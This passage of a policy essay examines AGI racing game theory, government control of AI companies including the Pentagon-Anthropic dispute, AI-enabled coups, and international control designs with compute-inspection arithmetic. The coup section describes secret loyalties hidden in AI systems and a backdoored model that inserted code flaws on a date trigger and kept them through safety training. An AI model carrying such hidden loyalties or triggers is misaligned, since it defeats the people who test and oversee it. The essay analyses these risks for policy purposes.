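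The trap applies to anyone who is confident in both assumptions. A more cautious supporter of racing could say that superintelligence might be decisive and that Beijing might not realise it in time. This position is consistent, but hard to maintain while publicly calling for a new Manhattan Project. Katzke and Futerman also assume that states mainly want security. For a government that wants to dominate others, racing alone may still have a payoff of 4.

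### A model of acting first

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to compare a nuclear first strike with the release of AGI. In his nuclear example, a state should strike only if the value of success exceeds a threshold:

V* = (I + (1 − p)D)/p

Here p is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can retaliate, I is the cost of the investment, which the state cannot recover, and D is the cost of catastrophe expressed in money. If p is 90 percent, I is $1 trillion and D is $100 trillion, the threshold is (1 + 0.1 × 100)/0.9, or about $12 trillion. If the enemy's forces are harder to destroy and p falls to 50 percent, the threshold rises to $102 trillion. Nobody can really put a price on nuclear war, but the formula shows that a worse catastrophe or a less reliable strike makes attacking less attractive, which is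 how deterrence works.

For AGI, p becomes the chance that the system is safe. If it is safe, the first state to release it takes everything, and if it is not, both states suffer the catastrophe. D therefore appears in the payoffs for going first and second, and cancels out when a state compares them. The threshold is I/p, or about $1.1 trillion with the same numbers, however bad the catastrophe is.

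A state that counts its own expected losses from the catastrophe would still need a prize of $12 trillion to make release worthwhile. If the prize is worth $5 trillion, each state would be better off if nobody released AGI, yet each rushes to release it first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the damage from the catastrophe, D, rises to $1,000 trillion, the region extends to about $112 trillion, because the greater damage raises the upper threshold but doesn't deter any state from rushing to release.

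The bleak result depends on the assumption that waiting offers no protection. In the AGI example, a state that waits will see its rival release an equally dangerous system, whereas waiting in the nuclear example keeps the peace. If there were only a 50 percent chance that the rival would go ahead, waiting would halve the risk of catastrophe and the threshold would rise from $1.1 trillion to about $6.7 trillion. A credible threat of sabotage could have this effect by making the rival less likely to finish. The result also assumes that the winner takes everything. If both states expected half the benefits, neither would gain by going first.

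Distrust makes the race worse. Suppose a government thinks its own AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 80 percent. By going first, it expects to reduce the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth $10 trillion. It would then spend $1 trillion to release its AGI first even if the system had no other value. If both governments think this way, the people who most fear a catastrophe may rush the most.

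Tan's model conflicts less with Katzke and Futerman than it seems. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of going first. That model describes states deciding whether to start a race, whereas Tan assumes the race is under way and the rival will not stop.

### Whether states would really attack

States have attacked nuclear programmes before, but their targets did not yet have nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. The two countries that lead in AI, by contrast, can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

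*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what pushes states towards preventive war and how far this applies to AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who draw on this work, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. An attacker would risk nuclear war to destroy computers that the rival might replace.

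Disbelief also restrains governments. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have experience of it, and governments that dismiss it have no reason to start a war over it. RAND research finds that the danger depends on what leaders believe, and the newsletter Import AI raises the question of whether experts should therefore tell them how powerful AI may become. Keeping leaders ignorant might make an attack less likely, but it would also leave them unprepared for AI that escapes control.

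This restraint could disappear quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States blockaded Cuba although President John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between "1 in 3" and even, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. Rendall and colleagues think leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also worry that the race could turn a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, into a war. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that countries such as Russia might choose war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's AI.

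A preventive attack therefore seems unlikely at present, but the lack of one so far is weak evidence of how governments would behave once they believed a rival was months from superintelligence.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in her chapter of the RAND volume that the greatest danger lies in the period before AGI arrives. States then know that something important is coming but not how close their rivals are or what those rivals intend, so they assume the worst. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty about each other contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the dangerous period if governments could observe one another's progress through test results and how much computing each used. Once AGI arrived, it could help leaders predict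 how an opponent would interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

Kreps is right that uncertainty can cause wars, but faster progress may not reduce that uncertainty. If progress became twice as fast, a seven-month lead would let the leader's model handle tasks about 15 times as long as its rival's could, instead of almost four times as long. The rival would also have less time to check alarming intelligence. It is also unclear when the dangerous period would end, since AGI might soon lead to superintelligence. Kenneth Payne's simulated crises give little reason to expect calm advice from AI.

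In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, makes the opposing case that speed itself is dangerous because competitors save time by neglecting safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax safeguards if others do. Companies that once tested models for months before release now give outside testers days or weeks.

Kreps argues that speed has to come with openness. Tan's analysis suggests that openness helps most while every state is still far from AGI, because each can see that it has time for safety work. But near the end of the race, a state that sees it is about to lose may release an unsafe system in self-defence.

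## The case for control by one responsible state

Most supporters of a state-led AI project accept that a race is dangerous but think one will happen anyway. They argue that if someone is going to develop advanced AI first, it should be a state with good institutions. Others want public ownership because they object to private owners holding so much power, and would object even if the United States had no rivals. The two arguments often appear together, but they support different policies.

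### Getting there before a dictatorship

Aschenbrenner expects the American government to be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks it absurd to leave superintelligence to a start-up: "Imagine if we had developed atomic bombs by letting Uber just improvise." He argues that a company can't keep its models safe from Chinese spies, and that its chief executive isn't accountable to voters. A government has intelligence agencies, a chain of command and, in America's case, two centuries of practice at limiting its leaders' power. He imagines the AI companies working for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, and doesn't expect it to buy them.

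The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a similar proposal in 2024. It asked Congress for long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give AI the highest priority in defence supply. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is a little misleading, because in the 1940s the government owned the bomb factories and the bombs, whereas under the commission's proposal it would pay private companies to build AGI without settling who would own it.

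In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, deny them to adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, making it steadily less attractive to hold out. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* objects that Anthropic conflates the claim that dangerous AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that America should keep a decisive advantage over China. The more convincing the warnings about catastrophe, the more reason Beijing has to treat American AI companies as part of a weapons programme.

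The security argument is strongest as a comparison. If decisive power is coming whatever anyone does, an elected government that courts can overrule is a better holder than a dictatorship. But a government project may speed up the race that is supposed to justify it. The comparison is also not a reason to replace a company that has good security and follows the government's rules.

### Taking it away from private owners

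In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls control of AI a question of sovereignty and argues that the people must win it. He would pay the owners nothing, unlike France, which paid heavily for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He also complains that a bill Anthropic is promoting would let a model kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, or do up to $1 billion of damage, before regulators stepped in. This is uncharitable, since California's 2025 AI safety law uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk, not to excuse smaller harms. But he has a point that a company is helping to write the rules that would restrain it.

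Confiscation without payment would probably fail in court. The American constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman had no authority to seize steel mills during the Korean War. Congress could authorize such a seizure, but it could not remove the duty to pay.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders make a milder proposal, which applies only if the companies fail. They would then split each company in two. National laboratories overseen by Congress would develop the models, and public utilities would run the data centres, much as they supply electricity and water. Staff would earn civil-service pay. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

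Neither company has failed, and Anthropic's revenue is growing fast. If they did fail, Google and Meta could hire any researchers who did not want a civil servant's salary. Several readers of Schneier's blog called the plan a bailout, and others said they did not trust the current administration with AI. The bailout complaint is partly unfair, because Schneier and Sanders rule out a golden parachute for executives and investors. The distrust is harder to answer, because a public laboratory would outlast any one administration but would have to work for whichever one was in power.

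Nationalisation would not settle what the government should do with the technology. Schneier and Sanders want open, transparent models and dismiss AGI as a fanciful goal, while Aschenbrenner wants a secret project to build superintelligence before China does. A government could take over a company in the name of openness and then classify its research.

### Degrees of control

The table lists the main forms of government control over a company, roughly from mildest to strongest.

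| Measure | What the government gains | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting | Knowledge of what models can do | A June 2026 order inviting developers to give 30 days' early access |
| Procurement | Use of models on agreed terms | Pentagon awards to four AI companies |
| Control over release | Power to delay or restrict a model | Temporary limits on Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 |
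| Equity stake | A share of profits, and perhaps votes | Shares in the chipmaker Intel |
| Compulsory orders | Service without the company's consent | A threat against Anthropic in February 2026 |
| Ownership | The final say over everything | None at a leading AI company |

The order is only approximate, because a small stake without votes gives a government less control than the power to stop a release.

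Fable 5 is an example of how control can grow without a new law. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business reportedly told officials about a way around the model's safeguards, and the government had Anthropic restrict access. Anthropic thought the problem was limited, and officials gave no specifics. Cloud providers, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised the decision, since nobody had established who had the authority to make it.

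The Cairo Review expects the leading companies to end up like defence contractors, privately owned but with security clearances, reporting duties and an obligation to put the government first in a crisis. It lists four events that could push Washington to take more control: a model with alarming new abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on a company's models, or a Chinese breakthrough. The first has arguably already happened with Mythos, which led to a voluntary testing scheme rather than a seizure.

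Compulsory orders are the strongest measure short of ownership. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill government orders before those of other customers, and officials use this power routinely. It also lets the president require companies to accept contracts and allocate their services on conditions the president sets, but administrations have rarely used these broader powers since the Korean War.

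Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the government's authority under the act depends largely on whether it demands an existing product or a new one. Claude without contractual limits on its use might count as an existing product on different terms. Retraining Claude to remove its safeguards looks more like making a new product, which the act does not clearly cover, and forcing the company to do this might violate its freedom of speech. But even a legally doubtful threat can work, because a company that disobeys an order risks criminal penalties.

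### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act and to declare the company a supply-chain risk.

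Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day be vital but says today's AI is too unreliable to run them. He also argues that surveillance law has fallen behind. Officials can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If he is right, a promise to use AI only lawfully offers little protection against such surveillance.

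He also called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a security risk and the other that it was essential to security. But an army could believe both that it needs a model and that the supplier's restrictions make it dangerous to rely on.

Business Today (2026) reported that on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, with a six-month transition. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped its threat of a compulsory order. The official letter arrived on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that the designation affected customers only where they used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts, and that Anthropic would sue.

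Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the courts reached different conclusions about them. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation, as Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Lin called it "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

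On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Since 2018 the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

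Elected officials, not suppliers, should decide how a country fights, so the Pentagon's position is reasonable in principle. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write the rules for military AI, so that neither Hegseth nor Amodei has to. Until it does, private ownership provides a check that a state project would lack. Anthropic could refuse, explain its refusal in public and sue. Employees of a government laboratory could resign, but they would be much less likely to get a court to consider the policy, particularly if it was secret.

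The dispute also shows that one company can't stop a government with several suppliers by refusing its terms. Other leading companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

### Public stakes and the Super Intelligence Force

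In June 2026 Trump said he wanted AI companies to give the public a share in their businesses, and predicted that "the public will become very rich". In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. The shares could become much more valuable, or fall. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) suggests that the offer was more a payment to avoid political attacks than a dividend for the public.

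A stake of this size would not give the government control, and it might make the government a worse regulator. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, points out that a state that owns part of a company may become reluctant to investigate it or break it up. He recommends putting the shares in a separate fund with few or no votes and not promising the company a rescue or an exemption from the law. These conditions would reduce the conflict of interest, but they would also stop the government from using its shares to control dangerous AI. A passive stake would keep AI's owners from taking all the profits but would not reduce their power.

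On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). A task force is very different from the project Aschenbrenner imagines, which would itself build superintelligence. But the choice of leader matters because intelligence agencies are used to working in secret. Secrecy helps protect a technology from foreign spies, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to see how officials use it.

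### How China directs its developers

China's government has more ways to direct private companies than Washington does. It makes developers register their models, reviews their security and handling of data, and influences who gets computing power. State-owned companies buy AI services and partner with developers. Since 2023, public chatbots have also had to uphold "core socialist values". The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering" and argues that it reduces Beijing's need to take companies over.

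Seizing an AI company could even be counterproductive. Chinese developers depend on talented engineers, commercial customers and the freedom to experiment, and a company that had to answer to officials on every decision might lose all three. Beijing might still do it if an indispensable company resisted guidance, a model caused serious unrest, or a war over Taiwan began. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would probably try tighter licensing and compulsory government access before seizing a company.

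The same article finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work, although American ones are. This may partly be because outsiders can see so little. In 2025 an American official alleged that DeepSeek was helping China's armed forces. Each side tends to assume the worst of the other. Chinese analysts took the Anthropic dispute as proof that Washington will not let a company's values obstruct its security policy, while American analysts often regard Chinese developers as effectively nationalised.

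### Who decides which state is responsible

Most Americans would probably define a responsible state as one with elections, independent courts and a free press. By that standard the United States is a better candidate than China. Anthropic won part of its case against the president, which no Chinese company could expect to do. But the case was still unresolved nine months after the dispute began, and if AI progress became very fast, a government could gain a great deal of power in that time.

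Other governments will judge by their own standards which state is responsible. A Chinese official could adapt Aschenbrenner's argument to say that somebody will build superintelligence, that America has a long record of invading other countries, and that China must therefore build it first. America's allies might also hesitate to accept American control. In January 2025 Trump refused to rule out using military force to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member.

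Aschenbrenner could rightly reply that the two states can make the same argument without being equally good, and that difference matters to anyone choosing between them. But there is no neutral judge to make the choice. If every great power concludes that it is the responsible one, they will race, and the one with the best institutions may not win.

Amodei's coalition would give more governments a say. But the United States would supply most of the models, so the others could restrain it only while it needed their chips, money or political support.

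### When rulers no longer need people

A state that deserves trust when a project begins may no longer deserve it by the time the project succeeds. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy.

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers and officials have to carry out orders, and engineers have to keep the electricity on. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, soldiers sent to the parliament moved slowly and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours. The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and the troops' passivity.

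Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, each with an independent 90 percent chance of going along. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent. If 20 copies of one AI model replace the officers, they will probably all behave the same way, so the chance could be close to 90 percent. The same uniformity could protect a democracy if developers trained the model to refuse, because then every copy would probably refuse.

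Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could go wrong. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the leader. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass every test and later take part in a coup. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and hack opponents.

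Secret loyalties are technically plausible. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which shows that a model can behave well in training and still contain a harmful instruction. But the experiment used a simple trigger and a much less capable model than today's, so it does not show that anyone could hide a plan for a coup.

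These dangers apply to companies as well as governments, and Amadori and colleagues' "snap coup" could start with a single engineer. But a president already commands an army and can give orders that look legal. Putting all the best AI into one government project would also leave fewer independent groups with models good enough to detect or resist a plot. The coup argument is therefore a stronger objection to a centralised project than to government testing or regulation.

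The proposed safeguards are meant to recreate the checks that human cooperation used to provide. Developers would train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and outside auditors would check it for secret loyalties. Companies would share their best models with several independent groups, such as legislators and safety researchers. Governments would buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier and set rules for its use, so that no single official could direct all of it.

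Using several suppliers seems the most robust of these measures, since a plotter would have to corrupt several models. The refusals are easier to defeat. A government with access to a model's files can retrain the model cheaply, and an AI that obeys the law still has to decide what the law is when a president and a court disagree. Anthropic's two limits on military use were a version of this safeguard. They covered surveillance and weapons, where AI could most easily replace reluctant people. The appeals court held that the Pentagon could reasonably treat a company that insisted on these limits as a security risk.

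### Reassuring everyone else

Even a state with perfect intentions would have to convince its rivals of them, or they might attack before its project succeeded. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not engage in "trampling", their term for using AI to threaten another country's survival. They draw on research into how states make believable promises, and they acknowledge how hard it would be to convince other countries.

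A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive for a state that did not intend to keep its promise. How much a signal proves depends heavily on when the state pays for it. Suppose an aggressive government expects to gain $10 trillion by attacking its rivals. If it spends $1 trillion now to show good intentions, it cannot recover that money by keeping its promise, so it still gains $10 trillion by breaking it. Paying up front therefore proves very little, because an aggressive state would still profit if it paid, waited and then attacked.

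A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its word works better, but it would have to exceed $10 trillion. Damage to the state's reputation is unlikely to be worth that much, especially if it no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Patell and Guest suggest putting something valuable in another country's hands. The United States could keep many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. To avoid losing the chips, the United States would have to seize them while defeating its victim. But the host would need to hold enough chips to make their loss unbearable, and Americans who favour a secure national project are unlikely to want so many outside the country.

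Another approach is to build limits into the technology. Developers could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that define how their models should behave. Engineers could make chips that prevent certain uses, though this might take several years. They could also make missiles that disable themselves on entering a rival's airspace, which only requires tracking the missile's location and is much easier than determining whether an enemy has attacked first.

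Rivals would have trouble verifying these limits. They would need to know that the models they inspected could not help with trampling, and that no others were hidden elsewhere. A model that seemed harmless might also invent a weapon that works without it, or help build a successor that has no limits. Locking a limit in permanently would make that harder, but it would also be dangerous, because engineers need to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong.

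The third approach relies on institutions. A president could appoint officials known for restraint, and Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes and a larger role in decisions to use force. These reforms are the easiest to begin, but presidents have often acted without Congress's approval, as they did in ordering air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. One proposed law on consulting Congress covers only combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, so it might not cover an AI-run attack that ended in an afternoon. Announcing special rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals who had not known that such weapons were close.

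Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases in which rivals are uncertain. Suppose Beijing would attack if it saw more than a 20 percent chance of being trampled. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can provide decisive power, a 50 percent chance that America would be the one to get that power, and a 90 percent chance that America would then use it. The combined risk is about 22 percent, so Beijing would attack. If modest signals of restraint reduced the chance of use to 60 percent, the combined risk would fall to 15 percent and Beijing would wait. If Beijing were already certain that America would get decisive power, the same signals would leave the risk at 60 percent. Restraint is therefore most useful early, while rivals still doubt that a decisive lead is possible.

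Washington's conduct in 2026 probably had the opposite effect. Foreign governments deciding how much to trust American restraint could see the Pentagon penalise a company for limiting the military use of its AI. One of the limits concerned surveillance of Americans, so they had little reason to expect gentler treatment than Americans would get.

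## The case for holding it in common

Foreign governments have little reason to rely on American restraint, just as Americans have little reason to rely on China's. Supporters of shared control argue that if advanced AI would let its holder impose its will on everyone, a state that let a rival hold it would depend on that rival's goodwill for its independence. No great power would willingly accept this, they argue, so the only arrangements acceptable to every state are that states hold the technology together or that nobody builds it.

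This shows what states could accept, but they might still fail to negotiate it. Some countries may also prefer that a friendly state hold the power alone. Japan, which already relies on American nuclear protection, might trust Washington more than a council that included Beijing. And if a lead in AI did not confer decisive power, states could live with a rival's lead, as they live with one another's nuclear weapons, and would have less reason to create an elaborate scheme to prevent it.

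### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with the atomic bomb, offered to give it up. A committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public official David Lilienthal had asked a group led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer to work out how. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* starts from the principle that nations should not be free to do intrinsically dangerous atomic work. It proposes an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, run the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations could still build safe reactors and do other research under licence from the Authority.

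Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, explains that Oppenheimer's group wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic research as well as enforce the rules, because inspectors who fell behind would not recognise a new threat.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch's main change was to add "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, according to OSTI's *International Control*. The United States would begin destroying its bombs only once the controls were in place, whereas the Soviet counterproposal put disarmament before controls. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own programme under Baruch's version while America still had the bomb, and the Soviet version would have required America to disarm with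 no way to check that others had done the same.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 31 December 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it in the Security Council. Stalin was close to having his own bomb and did not want to limit Soviet sovereignty (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined". The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had distrusted each other since early 1945, and by mid-1946 American officials had given up whatever hope they had of agreement. Neither government was trying very hard, so the episode is weak evidence that shared control cannot work. It is better evidence that negotiators have to settle who gives up what first.

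AI may be easier in that respect. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so an agreement not to build it would not leave one country with a monopoly while the others disarmed. Chips may also be easier to control than uranium. Uranium turned out to be much more common than experts believed in 1946, while the best chips still depend on machines from one Dutch company.

Most of the other differences make AI harder to govern by international agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments controlled early atomic research, while private companies lead in AI and already sell it around the world. Hiroshima had shown what an atomic bomb could do, but the danger of losing control of AI is subtler, and the argument for it relies more on theory. More bombs add little once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas nobody knows of a point at which better AI would stop being useful. A country that cheated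 on an AI agreement might therefore gain more than one that hid a few bombs.

### Five designs

Most proposals limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer can use to train a model. For scale, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model in 2024. The table compares five designs.

| Design | Who holds the models | Who votes | What is forbidden elsewhere | Enforcement |
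|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate, like the IAEA | Companies and states, as now | States on a governing board | Whatever the treaty bans | Inspections, then the Security Council |
| Joint laboratory, like CERN | The laboratory | Member states, one vote each | Nothing | None |
| Jointly owned operator, like Intelsat | The organisation | States, by shareholding | Unapproved training above 10²⁷ operations | Exclusion from AI trade |
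| Exclusive developer | One secure institution | Not specified | Other training above about 10²⁴ operations | National bans and export controls |
| Prohibition treaty | Present owners keep existing models | The United States and China, each with a veto | New training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

An inspectorate would change the least. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The IAEA, founded in 1957, is much weaker than the Authority Oppenheimer wanted, because it inspects nuclear material but does not own it. It also polices the unequal terms of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that had already tested nuclear weapons promised to negotiate disarmament, with no deadline, while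 the other members promised never to acquire them (*The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Asterisk). Countries could accept this partly because deterrence and alliances limited what the nuclear powers could do with their bombs. If AI removed those limits, few governments would let the United States and China keep their lead in exchange for inspections.

A joint AI laboratory could not work the way CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does. CERN lets countries share equipment that none of them would buy alone, and it needs no ban on rivals because hardly anyone could afford to copy it. Its annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs, a tiny fraction of what the largest American technology companies plan to invest this year. Without a ban on other projects, a joint AI laboratory on that budget would be one more small competitor. CERN also publishes its results. That would be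 a good policy for safety research, but publishing methods of building stronger models would be dangerous.

### A jointly owned operator

A leading country may choose to share a valuable technology, as the United States did with the first global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the system alone but founded Intelsat with its allies in 1964, largely to win over developing countries in its rivalry with the Soviet Union. It began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent. The satellites reached every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent.

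MacAskill applies this model to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he presents as a tentative sketch. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Other countries that stopped training frontier models would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

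The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Companies could buy shares from the 23 percent reserved for later investors, but would get no votes. If they bought all 23 percent, and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or about 68 percent, and could meet the voting requirement alone. The only remaining check would be the need for six of the nine founders to agree, and the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that rule.

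MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case America tries to take over. Half the computing power would be outside America, every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted models. Six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to decrypt them. Encryption would protect a stored model, but a model has to be decrypted to run. A government with soldiers in the building might also disconnect the kill switches, so the safeguards depend on engineering that prevents this.

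MacAskill presumes the United States would refuse to accept China as a founder, though China could join later. To China, the project would look much like an American one with more investors, so it addresses the allies' fear of American domination better than China's.

### One developer, or none

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI. It would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, and make stronger ones only after showing that these were safe. Every member country would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries. *Taking control* (2023) combines the consortium with a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone else may use, so that its researchers would not have to race.

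The proposal does not explain who would vote on the consortium's decisions, and it leaves open whether governments would ever agree. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, as proof that a large project can keep secrets, but it is a poor example because some of those people were Soviet spies.

Others want nobody to build superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building it with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that the book makes a much less complete case that a treaty is the best remedy, or that governments must adopt one now. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023)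 is an earlier draft of such a treaty and borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, and regulators could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The ban might last for decades, ending only when researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems and governments had dealt with other dangers, such as misuse.

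Scher and colleagues also argue that developers should stop before they train a dangerous model, because governments would then only have to control training. If developers stop later, governments must also control everyone who has a copy of the model.

An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus, so either country could block a surprise inspection of its own territory. Baruch lost Soviet support by trying to abolish the veto. Scher and colleagues keep it, and if a superpower refuses inspection, they rely on each country's intelligence agencies and, as a last resort, on sabotage or military strikes.

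### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would begin by finding the chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it to a declared site. Officials could search sales records and electricity use, and interview the technicians who build data centres. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. A site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

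Inspectors must next account for what the declared chips do. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, each chip performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so together they can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ in 30 days. Inspectors confirm that 95 percent of this capacity was used to answer customers' questions with existing models. The other 5 percent is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than enough for a banned training run. Some chips may have been idle, but the inspectors would need evidence of that. To rule out a banned run, they would have to account for more than 96 percent of the centre's capacity, or 99.6 percent if it had 100,000 chips.

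They would also have to worry about chips they had not found, which Miles Brundage calls "dark compute". A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. That would break the treaty, but the model would probably be weaker than the best ones of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in MacAskill's proposal, would take the same cluster 32 years.

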